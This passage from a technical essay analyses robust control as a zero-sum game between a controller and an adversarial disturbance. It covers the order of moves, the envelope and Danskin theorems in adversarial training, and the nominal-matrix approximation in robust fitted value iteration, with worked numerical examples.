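At the last step, starting from x = 0, the state stays put and the controller gets 0 if the players choose opposite signs. If they choose the same sign, the state moves by 2h and the controller gets −4h². The controller wants to differ and the adversary wants to match, so this is matching pennies, and whoever moves second wins. The shared Q-function doesn't capture this because it equals −x² − 2hx(u + ξ), which is 0 for all four pairs of actions when x = 0. The exact payoff also includes the term −h²(u + ξ)², through which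 the two actions interact.

Moving second gains the controller little, however. With steps of equal length, the controller ends the run with −4h² if it moves first in every step and with 0 if it moves second. The difference is 0.04 with ten steps and 0.0004 with a hundred. If the players can choose any number between −1 and 1, the loss from moving first falls to h². The controller's best choice at x = 0 is then to do nothing, but the adversary can still push the state a distance h from 0.

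### When shorter steps do not help

Plaksin and Kalev also give a game in which the order of moves matters equally at every step length. The state starts at 0 and moves at the rate cos(u + ξ) for one unit of time, where u and ξ are angles between −π and π, one chosen by each player. The controller's payoff is the final position.

Whoever moves second controls the sum, as with the payoff sin(u + ξ), so the state ends at +1 if the controller moves second and at −1 if the adversary does. Splitting the run into a thousand steps divides each player's gain per step by a thousand but multiplies the number of steps by a thousand, so the total gain stays the same.

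The result can also lie anywhere in between. *Zero-sum stochastic differential games without the Isaacs condition* (Hernández-Hernández and Sîrbu, 2016) studies games in which a coin toss or a fixed schedule determines which player sees the other's action in each step. As the steps shrink, the value approaches the solution of an equation whose Hamiltonian is the weighted average of max-min and min-max. In the cosine game, if the adversary sees the controller's angle in 60% of the steps and the controller sees the adversary's in the other 40%, the state ends at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A designer who models such a system has to know who sees whose action, because running the simulation at a higher frequency will not determine this.

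If both sides randomise and neither sees the angle the other has drawn, the value is 0. When the controller draws its angle uniformly from the whole circle, the cosine averages zero whatever the adversary does. With independent draws in each step, the final position has a standard deviation of √(h/2), or about 0.07 for a hundred steps, so shorter steps tend to bring it closer to its average. *Limit value of dynamic zero-sum games with vanishing stage duration* (Sorin, 2016) proves that the values of games with randomising players and a state that jumps among finitely many possibilities converge as the steps shrink, without needing Isaacs' condition. With discounting at a constant rate, a player who uses the optimal randomised actions of the limiting game loses at most an amount proportional to the longest step.

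### Slow and delayed control loops

A controller that issues commands frequently may still react slowly. If it issues a command every hundredth of a second but its sensor reports only once a second, the adversary can act for a full second before the controller detects the change. Fridman and colleagues (2005) treat digital control as continuous control with a delay, because the information behind a held command gets older until the next reading arrives.

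Başar (1991), in *Optimum H∞ designs under sampled state measurements*, studies a disturbance that acts continuously while the controller observes the state only at certain times. He finds the best guarantee from a differential equation whose solution must not blow up between observations. For the long-run example above, now in continuous time with dx/dt = u + ξ and with observations a time τ apart, the equation can be solved by hand. The guarantee is achievable if

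γ · arccos(1/γ) > τ

The threshold for γ² is 1 with continuous observation and rises to about 1.01 when observations are 0.1 apart, 1.83 when they are 1 apart and 14.6 when they are 5 apart. In this calculation, the controller can vary its action between observations, so the loss comes entirely from reacting late.

When the controller sees the state at irregular intervals, the worst case depends on the longest interval. Antunes and Hespanha prove this in *Optimal sampling schedules for h2 and h∞ state-feedback control* for linear systems in which the controller updates its action at every step but sees the state only at some of them. In their three-variable example, the smallest achievable γ is 3.8 if the controller sees the state at every step, 8.0 at every second step, 14.6 at every third and 54.6 at every sixth. Alternating gaps of one and three steps also give 14.6, although the controller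 sees the state as often as it does with a constant gap of two. Random noise isn't timed to the long gap, so the average cost under noise doesn't depend on that gap alone. By their formula, it is 33 for constant gaps of two, 59 for the alternating schedule and 74 for constant gaps of three.

A larger γ also means that the controller tolerates less simulator error. Cui and colleagues use the small-gain theorem, which says that a loop that amplifies disturbances by less than γ stays stable under any model error that amplifies signals by at most 1/γ. In Antunes and Hespanha's example, reading the state at every second step instead of every step therefore roughly halves the largest model error for which the theorem can guarantee stability. If a robot's sensor data arrive late, training its controller in a simulator that supplies a fresh state at every step understates what a disturbance can do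 before the controller responds.

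## What the envelope theorem allows the controller to leave out

When the controller commits first, its payoff from an action u is the worst case

φ(u) = min over ξ of H(u, ξ)

To improve u, the controller needs the slope of φ. It can compute this slope without predicting how the adversary would adjust its disturbance after a small change in u because, by the envelope theorem, the adjustment has no first-order effect on the payoff. Robust fitted value iteration and the usual way of training image classifiers to withstand tampering both rely on this result.

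### Why the reaction term vanishes

Let ξ*(u) be the best response to u, and suppose that it varies smoothly with u. Then φ(u) = H(u, ξ*(u)), and the chain rule gives

dφ/du = ∂H/∂u + (∂H/∂ξ)(dξ*/du)

The first term is the direct effect of changing u, and the second is the reaction term. If ξ* lies strictly inside the adversary's limits, ∂H/∂ξ must be zero there, since otherwise the adversary could lower the payoff further with a small move. The reaction term is then zero however strongly the adversary reacts. *Envelope Theorem* (Oyama, 2025) gives this derivation for a general optimisation problem.

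As an example, take a motor whose strength the adversary can change from 1 to 1 + kξ. Changing it costs the adversary ½ξ², which counts in the controller's favour:

H(u, ξ) = (1 + kξ)u − ½u² + ½ξ²

The best response is ξ* = −ku, so the harder the controller drives the motor, the more the adversary weakens it. Substituting this into H gives φ(u) = u − ½(1 + k²)u², which has slope 1 − (1 + k²)u. The direct effect, 1 + kξ − u, equals this slope when ξ = −ku.

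Suppose k = 1 and u = 0.4, so that ξ* = −0.4 and the payoff is 0.24. If the controller raises u to 0.5 and the adversary does not adjust, the payoff rises to 0.255. If the adversary does adjust, the payoff rises only to 0.25, so the adjustment lowers it by 0.005. When u rises by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the adjustment lowers the payoff by only 0.00005. Making the step ten times smaller makes this reduction a hundred times smaller, so the adversary's reaction does not affect the slope of the payoff.

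The theorem lets the controller ignore how the adversary's response ξ*(u) changes with u, but the controller must still evaluate the direct effect at ξ*(u). With k = 1, this leads to u = ½ and a worst-case payoff of ¼. A controller that assumed an undisturbed motor (ξ = 0) would compute a slope of 1 − u and choose u = 1, which has a worst-case payoff of 0.

### Responses at the edge of the limits

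An adversary's best response is often at the edge of its limits, as with the pushed pendulum and the cart of uncertain mass. There ∂H/∂ξ need not be zero, but the reaction term still vanishes if the limits are fixed. The cart's adversary would gain from a mass above m₂, but the limits don't allow one, so the mass stays at m₂ when the controller changes its force slightly. If the limit is a ball, the best response may slide along the surface as u changes. The gradient ∂H/∂ξ is perpendicular to the surface at that point, so sliding doesn't change the payoff to first order.

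A more general proof avoids differentiating ξ* at all. Fix an action ū and any best response ξ̄ to it. The gap H(u, ξ̄) − φ(u) is never negative, because φ(u) is the minimum over all disturbances, and it is zero at u = ū. The gap is therefore smallest at ū, so its slope there is zero if it has one, and

dφ/du = ∂H/∂u at (ū, ξ̄)

Milgrom and Segal (2002) show in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* that the formula holds for any set of available disturbances, wherever the optimised payoff is differentiable. For example, it holds when the adversary chooses whether to wire the motor forwards (b = 1) or backwards (b = −1) and the payoff is bpu − ½cu². When pu is positive, the adversary chooses b = −1, so φ(u) = −pu − ½cu². The slope of φ is −p − cu, which is the direct effect of u on the payoff with b held at −1.

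The version of the envelope theorem most used in machine learning comes from military planning. Danskin (1967), in *The directional derivative*, lets the second player choose from any fixed compact set. Danskin was thinking of problems such as building defences in concrete long before a battle, when the attacker will know exactly what they are. He therefore made the theorem for sequential play, although methods that assume simultaneous play now use it too. The theorem also covers points where φ has a kink. If the controller moves in direction d, φ changes at the rate d·∂H/∂u, evaluated at whichever best response makes this rate lowest.

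The theorem saves the same work when the inner problem is to choose a whole sequence of actions. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to set a penalty and an inner optimisation to find the best actions under it. To find how the optimal value changes with the network's parameters, they differentiate only the penalty and hold the optimal actions fixed.

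### Several best responses

At u = 0 the two wirings of the motor are equally bad for the controller, and φ(u) = −|pu| − ½cu² has a kink. If p is positive, the direct effect is p for the forward wiring and −p for the backward one. Neither is the slope of φ, because φ has no slope at u = 0. A controller that used the forward wiring's gradient would increase u and lower its worst-case payoff, which was already at its maximum.

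Exact ties between disturbances matter because the controller's best worst case is often at one. As the controller keeps improving its payoff against the worst disturbance, it will often reach a point where another disturbance becomes equally bad.

With more than one control, following the gradient can make the worst case worse even where a different step would improve it. Suppose the controller sets u₁ and u₂, and the adversary chooses between disturbance A, with payoff 2u₁ + u₂, and disturbance B, with payoff −u₁ + u₂. At u₁ = u₂ = 0 both payoffs are zero. The table shows the effect of a small step of size t.

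| Change in (u₁, u₂) | Payoff under A | Payoff under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2t, t), the gradient for A | 5t | −t | −t |
| (−t, t), the gradient for B | −t | 2t | −t |
| (0, t) | t | t | t |

Following either gradient makes the worst case worse, while raising u₂ alone improves it.

This problem went unnoticed for some years in work on image classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) derived from Danskin's theorem that the gradient at any worst-case input, if nonzero, gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that moving in this direction can increase that loss. The right direction depends on all the worst-case inputs, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. To fix this,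 Latorre and colleagues find several of these inputs and estimate the steepest descent direction from them.

The function φ can have kinks even when the payoff H is smooth. In one of Oyama's examples, with the signs reversed, H is a polynomial in u and ξ, but φ(u) = −⅔|u| because the adversary's best response jumps from −1 to 1 as u passes zero. A unique best response rules out a kink if the adversary's set is compact and both H and ∂H/∂u are jointly continuous in u and ξ, but uniqueness alone is not enough.

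### An inexact best response

In reinforcement learning the adversary is usually a partly trained network, so it plays some ξ̂ near ξ*. The controller's computed slope is then wrong by about H_uξ(ξ̂ − ξ*), where the mixed second derivative H_uξ measures how much the disturbance changes the effect of the controller's action. For the motor of adjustable strength, the error is exactly k(ξ̂ − ξ*). For a separable payoff such as the pushed pendulum's, H_uξ is zero, so a badly chosen push does not distort the direct effect. It can still distort the controller's behaviour through the value function, which the controller learns from the pushes it experiences.

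An adversary whose payoff is nearly optimal can still produce a poor gradient. In the motor example, playing ξ̂ instead of ξ* raises the payoff above its minimum by only ½(ξ̂ − ξ*)². An adversary within 0.005 of the minimum may be off by 0.1 in ξ, which puts the controller's slope off by 0.1k. Halving the slope error requires cutting the payoff gap to a quarter.

*Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) bounds the error in the gradient by a constant times the distance between ξ̂ and ξ*. It also gives a bound proportional to the adversary's shortfall in payoff, but this second bound assumes that the payoff changes at least in proportion to the distance. That assumption fails at a smooth interior best response, where the payoff is flat.

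A large enough mistake by the adversary can stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the adversary has to maximise max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x′ = 1, but the function is flat for every x′ below zero, so a gradient-based search can get stuck there. If it does, the learner's gradient can be zero.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the adversary's search is inexact, but reports that training works well in practice against the kind of disturbance used in training. One reason is that a disturbance at a local optimum is still the worst within some smaller set of disturbances. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* applies the theorem to that smaller set, so the learner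 at least makes progress against the disturbance the adversary found. This argument requires the local optimum to be unique within the smaller set, and it does not guarantee progress against disturbances outside it.

### Limits that depend on the controller's action

Suppose that a controller can brace a machine by an amount u between 0 and 1. Bracing costs u/2 and prevents the adversary from choosing ξ below u. The payoff is

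H(u, ξ) = ξ − u/2, with ξ between u and 1

The adversary chooses ξ* = u, so φ(u) = u/2, which has slope +½. With ξ held fixed, bracing changes the payoff only through its cost, so its direct effect is −½. A controller that followed the direct effect would remove all the bracing and receive 0, whereas full bracing would earn ½.

In the chain rule, ∂H/∂ξ and dξ*/du both equal 1, so the reaction term is 1 and the total derivative is −½ + 1 = ½. The general proof fails here because it compares φ(u) with the payoff from the old response ξ̄. Once the controller braces harder, the adversary can no longer choose ξ̄, and H(u, ξ̄) can be lower than φ(u).

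The standard repair is to charge the adversary a price λ for breaking the limit and differentiate the result, called the Lagrangian:

L(u, ξ, λ) = ξ − u/2 + λ(u − ξ)

At the best response, ∂L/∂ξ = 1 − λ must be zero, so λ = 1. The slope is then ∂L/∂u = −½ + λ = ½, as it should be. *Classical Envelope Theorem* (Border, 2006) proves the general formula for constraints that hold with equality, as this one does at ξ* = u. Because ξ* = u, the added term λ(u − ξ) is zero along the best response, so L equals H there and we can apply the chain rule to L. The terms for changes in ξ and λ drop out because ∂L/∂ξ = 0 and ∂L/∂λ = u − ξ* = 0.

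Goktas and Greenwald extend the formula to worst-case payoffs with kinks by combining the Lagrangian's gradients at all the best responses. For every u, the adversary must have an option that satisfies the linked limits with room to spare; otherwise, a suitable λ might not exist. In one of their examples, with the signs reversed, the payoff is −u² − ξ − 1 and u + ξ may not exceed zero. The direct effect is −2u, but the true slope is 1 − 2u. Starting from u = ⅛ with a step size of 1, a controller that follows the direct effect alternates between ⅛ and −⅛, which average to 0. One that follows the true slope alternates between ⅛ and ⅞, which average to the correct answer, ½.

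Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald warn in *Convex-Concave 0-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games* that adjusting λ by gradient steps alongside the controller's action can settle on points that are not Stackelberg equilibria, even in simple games. Their method instead finds the adversary's response and λ for the current action before each controller step.

Sometimes a change of variables makes the adversary's limits fixed, so the ordinary theorem applies. In the bracing example, we can write ξ = u + (1 − u)w and let the adversary choose w between 0 and 1. The payoff becomes u/2 + (1 − u)w, the adversary chooses w = 0, and the direct effect of u is now ½. The same method works for an adversary that may alter each action by up to 10%, if the designer lets it choose the percentage instead of the size of the change.

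### Different objectives

The reaction term vanishes because the adversary has already minimised H. Sinander (2022) proves in *The Converse Envelope Theorem* that the envelope formula is equivalent to a first-order condition, which here means that small changes in ξ must leave the controller's payoff unchanged. An adversary that optimises a different objective satisfies such a condition only for that objective, so ∂H/∂ξ is generally not zero at the disturbance it chooses.

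A designer can create this problem by accident. Suppose that the adversary with the adjustable motor still pays ½ξ² for its disturbance, but the designer leaves this out of the controller's payoff, which becomes

J(u, ξ) = (1 + kξ)u − ½u²

The adversary still chooses ξ* = −ku, and the direct effect is still 1 − (1 + k²)u, but there is now a reaction term of −k²u. With k = 1, a controller that ignores the reaction term chooses u = ½ and receives ⅛. If it includes the term, it chooses u = ⅓ and receives ⅙, because the adversary weakens the motor less when the controller drives it less hard.

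Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, give the adversary a different objective on purpose. An adversary that only minimises the controller's reward may create environments in which no controller could succeed. Theirs maximises

α · (−controller's return) + (1 − α) · (best return any controller could get in that environment)

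At α = ½, the adversary's objective rewards environments where the controller does much worse than it could. The controller's gradient must then include the reaction term, and Huang and colleagues calculate dξ*/du from the second derivatives of that objective. At α = 1 the game is zero-sum again, and the term is zero whenever the adversary has reached an interior best response.

They also cite a result that the controller does at least as well at a Stackelberg equilibrium as at any Nash equilibrium if the adversary always has exactly one best response. In the motor example, the Nash equilibrium is u = ½ and the Stackelberg equilibrium is u = ⅓, so accounting for the adversary's reaction gains the controller ⅙ − ⅛ = 1/24.

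### Curvature and step size

The reaction drops out of the slope of φ, but it remains in the curvature. Suppose the best response is interior, and differentiate dφ/du = H_u(u, ξ*(u)) once more, with subscripts marking partial derivatives:

φ″ = H_uu + H_uξ(dξ*/du)

The condition H_ξ(u, ξ*(u)) = 0 holds for every u, so its derivative is zero as well, which gives dξ*/du = −H_ξξ⁻¹H_ξu. Therefore

φ″ = H_uu − H_uξ H_ξξ⁻¹ H_ξu

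This formula requires the matrix H_ξξ to be invertible. At an interior minimum it is then positive definite, so the subtracted term can only lower φ″. If the best response instead stays at a fixed corner of the adversary's limits, such as the heaviest mass, dξ*/du is zero and φ″ = H_uu.

This affects how large a step the controller can safely take. In the original motor example, H_uu = −1 but φ″ = −(1 + k²). Suppose k = 2 and the adversary finds its new best response after every step. A controller that considered only H_uu would use a step size of 1, which would reach the optimum in one step against a fixed disturbance. The true curvature is −5, so even though the gradient is correct, each step overshoots and leaves the controller on the other side of the optimum, four times as far away as before. Any step size below 0.4 converges, and 0.2 reaches the optimum in one step.

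Reversing the signs in an example of Border's gives H = (ξ − u)² − u − 1. For any fixed ξ, H curves upwards in u, but the adversary's best response, ξ* = u, makes φ(u) = −u − 1 a straight line. Goktas and Greenwald give a case where the reaction makes the controller's problem easier. With the signs reversed, their payoff is ½u²ξ² − u³ξ, which for some ξ is not concave in u. The adversary responds with ξ = u, and φ(u) = −½u⁴ is concave, so the controller can climb it without getting stuck at a local maximum.

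The curvature also explains why the order of moves can matter even when the envelope theorem holds. Let H = ½u² + 2uξ + ½ξ², with u between −1 and 1 and ξ between −2 and 2. If the controller commits first, the adversary plays ξ* = −2u, so φ(u) = −(3/2)u² and the controller does best with u = 0, for a payoff of 0. The theorem gives the correct slope, −3u, at every u. But the adversary responds to u = 0 with ξ = 0, and if ξ stayed there, the controller could get ½ by switching to u = 1 or u = −1, so (0, 0) is not a saddle point. If the adversary had to commit first, the controller would get ½ instead of 0.

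The missing condition is concavity in u, which the earlier proof of a saddle point relied on. If H is concave in u, the controller can find an interior optimum by solving H_u = 0 while holding the disturbance at its saddle-point value, as in simultaneous play.

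## Robust fitted value iteration and its simultaneous-play assumption

Robust fitted value iteration starts deriving the controller's action from the condition H_u = 0, which omits the adversary's reaction, as the envelope theorem allows. It then simplifies the condition further, a separate step that is easy to confuse with the first. Lutter and colleagues presented the method at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2021. It trains a single network to learn the value function V and uses formulas to compute both the action and the disturbance from V's gradient p, so neither player needs a policy network.

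### The algorithm without an adversary

Value iteration starts from a guess at V and improves it repeatedly. At each state it finds the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, and that sum becomes the state's new value. A computer can try every action when there are only a few, but with continuous actions it would have to solve an optimisation problem at every state in every round.

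*Value Iteration in Continuous Actions, States and Time* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by assuming control-affine motion, a(x) + B(x)u, and a reward of the form q(x) − g(u), as for the pushed pendulum. It also assumes that the action cost g is strictly convex.

They expand the value of the next state over a short time step and let the step shrink to zero. This leaves the Hamiltonian without its disturbance, so the controller only has to maximise pᵀB(x)u − g(u). At the maximum B(x)ᵀp = ∇g(u). Because g is strictly convex, its gradient has an inverse, and

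u = (∇g)⁻¹(B(x)ᵀp)

Each entry of B(x)ᵀp measures how quickly one of the controls raises V, and the action cost determines how large the action should be. With a quadratic cost, the action is proportional to B(x)ᵀp. For their experiments, Lutter and colleagues chose a cost that grows without bound as the action approaches the motor's limit u_max. For a single motor this gives u = (2u_max/π) arctan(B(x)ᵀp/κ), where κ scales the action cost, so the action always stays within the motor's limit.

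The formula is exact only in continuous time. Lutter and colleagues consider it accurate enough for most robots, which have natural frequencies below 5 Hz and controllers that run above 100 Hz.

### Four disturbances

The robust version adds four adversaries, each representing a way a simulator can be wrong. The state disturbance covers physics the simulator leaves out, and the action disturbance covers imperfect motors. The model disturbance changes physical parameters θ, such as masses and lengths, and the observation disturbance covers sensor errors.

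| Disturbance | Rate at which the state moves | Adversary's choice of ξ |
|---|---|---|
| State | a(x) + B(x)u + ξ | −αp/‖p‖ |
| Action | a(x) + B(x)(u + ξ) | −αB(x)ᵀp/‖B(x)ᵀp‖ |
| Model | a(x; θ + ξ) + B(x; θ + ξ)u | μ − Δ sign(z), with z = (∂a/∂θ + (∂B/∂θ)u)ᵀp |
| Observation | a(x + ξ) + B(x + ξ)u | −αz/‖z‖, with z = (∂a/∂x + (∂B/∂x)u)ᵀp |

*In all four cases the controller plays u = (∇g)⁻¹(B(x)ᵀp), with the undisturbed matrix.*

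The state, action and observation disturbances may have any direction and a length of at most α. The disturbance to each model parameter lies in its own interval, with midpoint μ and half-width Δ. Lutter and colleagues let every parameter be wrong by up to 15%, so μ is zero and Δ is 0.15 times the parameter. The vector z measures how the payoff changes with the disturbance. If a larger mass would raise the payoff, for example, the adversary picks the smallest mass allowed.

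The state and action disturbances need no approximation because both make the payoff separable, as in the examples of the pushed pendulum and the motor whose reward penalises the requested action.

The observation disturbance ξ shifts the state at which the simulator computes the motion and leaves the sensor reading unchanged. Lutter and colleagues call this identical to changing the observed state, but the two are only approximately the same. Although the shift gives the right velocity for a machine that is at x + ξ when its controller believes it is at x, the reward and the value gradient are still evaluated at x.

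### Replacing the disturbed matrix

The model and observation disturbances change B, so they multiply the controller's action. The proofs for the two are nearly the same. For the model disturbance, the players contest

pᵀa(θ + ξ) + pᵀB(θ + ξ)u − g(u)

Lutter and colleagues first fix u and find the adversary's best response, ξ*(u) = μ − Δ sign(z(u)). The derivatives in z are evaluated at the undisturbed parameters, so this formula is exact if the payoff is monotonic in each parameter throughout its range, as it is for the cart's mass. Otherwise it is a linear approximation.

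They then substitute ξ*(u) into the payoff and maximise over u. By the envelope theorem they can leave out the derivative of ξ*, which gives

B(θ + ξ*(u))ᵀp = ∇g(u)

The paper prints g(u) on the right, which must be a typo because the left side has one entry for each control and g(u) is a single number. The derivation for the non-robust algorithm has the gradient instead.

So far the controller has taken full account of the disturbance. But the worst disturbance depends on the action, so u now appears on both sides of the equation. Lutter and colleagues write that this equation cannot be solved without approximation, because B need not be invertible with respect to θ.

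Simple cases can be solved by trying the ends of the adversary's range. Suppose a motor has strength 1 + ξ, with ξ between −0.15 and 0.15, and the payoff is (1 + ξ)u − ½u². For the weakest motor, the best u is 0.85. The adversary's best response to 0.85 is to weaken the motor fully, so this is a solution. For the strongest motor, the best u is 1.15, but this is not a solution because the adversary would then weaken the motor. With n uncertain parameters, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try.

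The equation can also have no solution. Suppose that a stronger motor also creates more drag, so that the payoff is (1 + ξ)u − 0.9ξ − ½u². The adversary strengthens the motor when u is below 0.9 and weakens it when u is above 0.9. The payoff peaks at u = 1.15 with the strongest motor and at u = 0.85 with the weakest, so the worst-case payoff rises until u reaches 0.9 and falls after that. The best action is therefore 0.9, but the adversary's response jumps there, so the worst-case payoff has a kink and no slope to set to zero.

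To get a formula that always works, Lutter and colleagues replace B(θ + ξ*(u)) with the undisturbed matrix B(θ). With this nominal-matrix approximation, u appears only on the right-hand side of the equation, and the solution is u = (∇g)⁻¹(B(θ)ᵀp). The envelope theorem does not justify the approximation, because under the theorem the controller must evaluate the direct effect of its action at the worst disturbance, and the approximation uses the matrix with no disturbance.

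### The two reasons for the approximation

Lutter and colleagues give two reasons for thinking the approximation is feasible. One is that if the adversary could change the dynamics significantly at each step, the system would not be controllable, and no policy could do the task.

That argument applies to small disturbances. B varies smoothly, so a small enough disturbance hardly changes it, whatever the players know about each other. But a system can remain controllable under large disturbances. A motor that loses half its strength can still push in both directions, so the machine remains controllable, but with a quadratic cost, the action that suits the undamaged motor is twice the action that suits the weakened one.

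The other reason concerns the order of play. Lutter and colleagues argue that, under the approximation, neither side "can react to the action of the other", so both have to choose at the same time. They call this assumption common and cite a tutorial on reachability.

Their formulas do not fit this description. The algorithm first computes the action u, then uses it to compute z, which determines the model disturbance. z also contains ∂B/∂θ, the rate at which the disturbance changes the matrix. If the disturbance did not change B, this derivative would be zero, u would drop out of z, and the game would be separable. Lutter and colleagues apply the approximation only to the controller's action and keep the adversary's full effect on the matrix.

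A formula for ξ that contains u can be consistent with simultaneous play, because an adversary can predict a deterministic controller's action without seeing it. At a saddle point, though, each side's choice must be the best response to the other's. The adversary's choice is a best response whenever its formula is exact, but the controller's usually is not. The motor without drag has a saddle point at u = 0.85 and ξ = −0.15. The nominal-matrix approximation gives u = 1 instead, because the controller computes its action as if the motor had its full strength. No assumption about the order of moves can explain this difference, since both orders of sequential play lead to the saddle point.

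A more accurate description is that the adversary responds to the controller and the controller ignores the adversary's effect on the matrix.

### Swapping max and min

Lutter and colleagues also state, citing Isaacs, that the maximisation and minimisation can be done in either order. For the model and observation disturbances, they add that both orders give the same action and disturbance and require the same approximation.

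The approximate formulas agree for both orders of play. If the adversary commits to ξ first, the controller's exact reply is (∇g)⁻¹(B(θ + ξ)ᵀp), and replacing the disturbed matrix with the undisturbed one gives the same action as before. The adversary's formula then follows from the envelope theorem with the roles reversed. But two exact problems with different answers can lead to the same approximate formula, so this agreement does not prove that the order doesn't matter in the original game.

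The swap's conditions on the action always hold in this setting, because the motion is affine (linear plus a constant) in u and g is convex, which makes the Hamiltonian concave in u for every disturbance. Whether the conditions on the adversary hold depends on how ξ enters a and B. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) covers the case where the motion is affine in the disturbance for every action and in the action for every disturbance, and the set of actions and the action cost are convex. The max-min and min-max Hamiltonians are then equal. This case allows products such as ξu, so a model disturbance qualifies if the uncertain parameters enter a and B linearly. The swap also holds for a single mass that appears only as 1/m in front of the action, as the cart showed.

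Angles can break the condition. Suppose a platform has a main thruster with a constant force of 1 and, at right angles to it, a side thruster whose force u the controller chooses. The adversary can tilt the platform by an angle ξ of up to α in either direction. If the platform moves in the desired direction at a rate equal to the force in that direction, and the value gradient is 1,

H(u, ξ) = cos ξ + u sin ξ − ½u²

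The motion is control-affine, the reward is separable and everything is smooth, as Lutter and colleagues require. If the controller commits first, the adversary tilts the platform so that any side thrust pushes the wrong way, so the controller does best to leave the side thruster off and gets a payoff of cos α. If the adversary commits first, the controller chooses u = sin ξ and gets cos α + ½sin²α. With a maximum tilt of α = 30 degrees, the payoffs are 0.866 and 0.991.

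The adversary's formula can fail on the same platform. The undisturbed matrix is sin 0 = 0, so the controller leaves the side thruster off, which happens to be the right choice if it commits first. At u = 0 and no tilt, z is zero, so the formula gives a tilt of zero for the adversary. But tilting the platform by 30 degrees in either direction would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0.866.

Lutter and colleagues published a later journal version, *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The derivation is cleaner because they start from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation instead of expanding the value over a short step, but the argument is unchanged. They use the same approximation, give the same two reasons for it, and repeat both the claim about swapping and the misprinted g.

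### How the adversary changes the controller's behaviour

The robust algorithm computes the controller's action with the same formula as the non-robust algorithm, so given the same value function V, the two would choose the same action in every state. The journal version notes this for the state disturbance. Any robustness must therefore come from V, which the robust algorithm learns by simulating the disturbed machine.

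In each round, the algorithm takes a set of sampled states, either spread evenly over a bounded region or collected from the current policy's own runs. From each state x₀ it simulates the machine for a time T while both players follow their formulas, using the gradient of the current estimate V_k. For each time t along the way,

R_t = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ρτ) r(x_τ, u_τ) dτ + e^(−ρt) V_k(x_t)

This is the reward collected up to time t plus the current estimate of everything after it. The target for V(x₀) is a weighted average of these estimates:

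V_target(x₀) = ∫₀ᵀ βe^(−βt) R_t dt + e^(−βT) R_T

The weights add up to 1, and Lutter and colleagues choose T so that the last weight is 0.0001. They look this far ahead because one very short step adds little new information, so learning from single steps would be slow.

The algorithm then adjusts the network to bring its values as close as possible to the targets, and starts the next round. The network has the form

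V(x) = −(x − x_goal)ᵀ L(x)L(x)ᵀ (x − x_goal)

where L(x) is a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal. V is therefore zero at the goal and negative everywhere else, and the controller applies no force at the goal. Exact value iteration converges for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, but fitting a network to the targets can break that guarantee.

The simulated adversary is not quite the worst case. Lutter and colleagues vary the strength of the state, action and observation disturbances with a random process, so that the controller can still discover good actions. The algorithm also applies all four disturbances together, but the proofs treat them one at a time, and combined disturbances can interact. Suppose a controller requests u = 0.1 from a motor of strength 1 + ξ_θ, the action disturbance can shift the request by up to 0.2, and p = 1. An adversary following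 the formulas shifts the request to −0.1 and weakens the motor by 15%, for a payoff of −0.085 before the action cost. Strengthening the motor by 15% would lower the payoff to −0.115, because the motor is now pushing the wrong way.

A problem with one state variable shows how the approximation affects what the controller learns. The state x changes at the rate (1 + ξ)u, with ξ between −0.15 and 0.15, and the reward is −x² − u² without discounting. The value function has the form V = −Px², so p = −2Px and the controller's formula gives u = −Px. Without an adversary, P = 1 and the controller plays u = −x.

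With the adversary, the motor always runs at 85% of its strength. The equation for V becomes

0 = −x² − P²x² + 2(0.85)P²x²

so P ≈ 1.195, and the controller pushes about 20% harder than before. A controller that used the disturbed matrix would play u = −0.85Px. Its equation gives P = 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18, and its action is again u = −x. Weakening the motor makes it more costly to be away from zero, which is a reason to push harder, but it also makes each push less effective, which is a reason to push less. In this problem the two effects cancel exactly. The nominal-matrix approximation keeps the first effect, because it works through V, and drops the second.

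## What the approximation costs the controller

With the nominal-matrix approximation, the controller acts as if its motors had full strength, even though the adversary weakens them. For a single motor, the loss is easy to calculate exactly. A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the loss for machines with many motors.

### A motor of uncertain strength

Let a motor have strength b, which the adversary can raise or lower by up to Δ. The part of the payoff that the players contest is

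H(u, ξ) = p(b + ξ)u − ½cu², with ξ between −Δ and Δ

Suppose that p = b = c = 1 and Δ < 1. If the controller moves first and picks a positive u, the adversary weakens the motor fully, and the payoff is (1 − Δ)u − ½u². The controller's best choice is u = 1 − Δ, which gives a payoff of (1 − Δ)²/2. If the adversary moves first, it also picks ξ = −Δ, because a motor of known strength 1 + ξ is worth (1 + ξ)²/2 to the controller. The controller then picks u = 1 − Δ, as before. These two choices form a saddle point, so they are also the solution when neither side sees the other's choice.

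The nominal-matrix controller maximises u − ½u² and picks u = 1. The adversary weakens the motor fully, which leaves a payoff of (1 − Δ) − ½ = ½ − Δ. The loss compared with the saddle point is

(1 − Δ)²/2 − (½ − Δ) = Δ²/2

| Δ | Worst case for u = 1 − Δ | Worst case for u = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.36125 | 0.35 | 0.01125 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | −0.1 | 0.18 |

At Δ = 0.15, the parameter error that Lutter and colleagues allow for, the approximation reduces the worst-case payoff by about 3%. At Δ = 0.6, the controller would do better to leave the motor off, while a controller that allowed for the weakness would still get a payoff of 0.08.

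The controller gets (1 − Δ)²/2 under all three orders of play, so the loss comes from ignoring the disturbance, not from the order.

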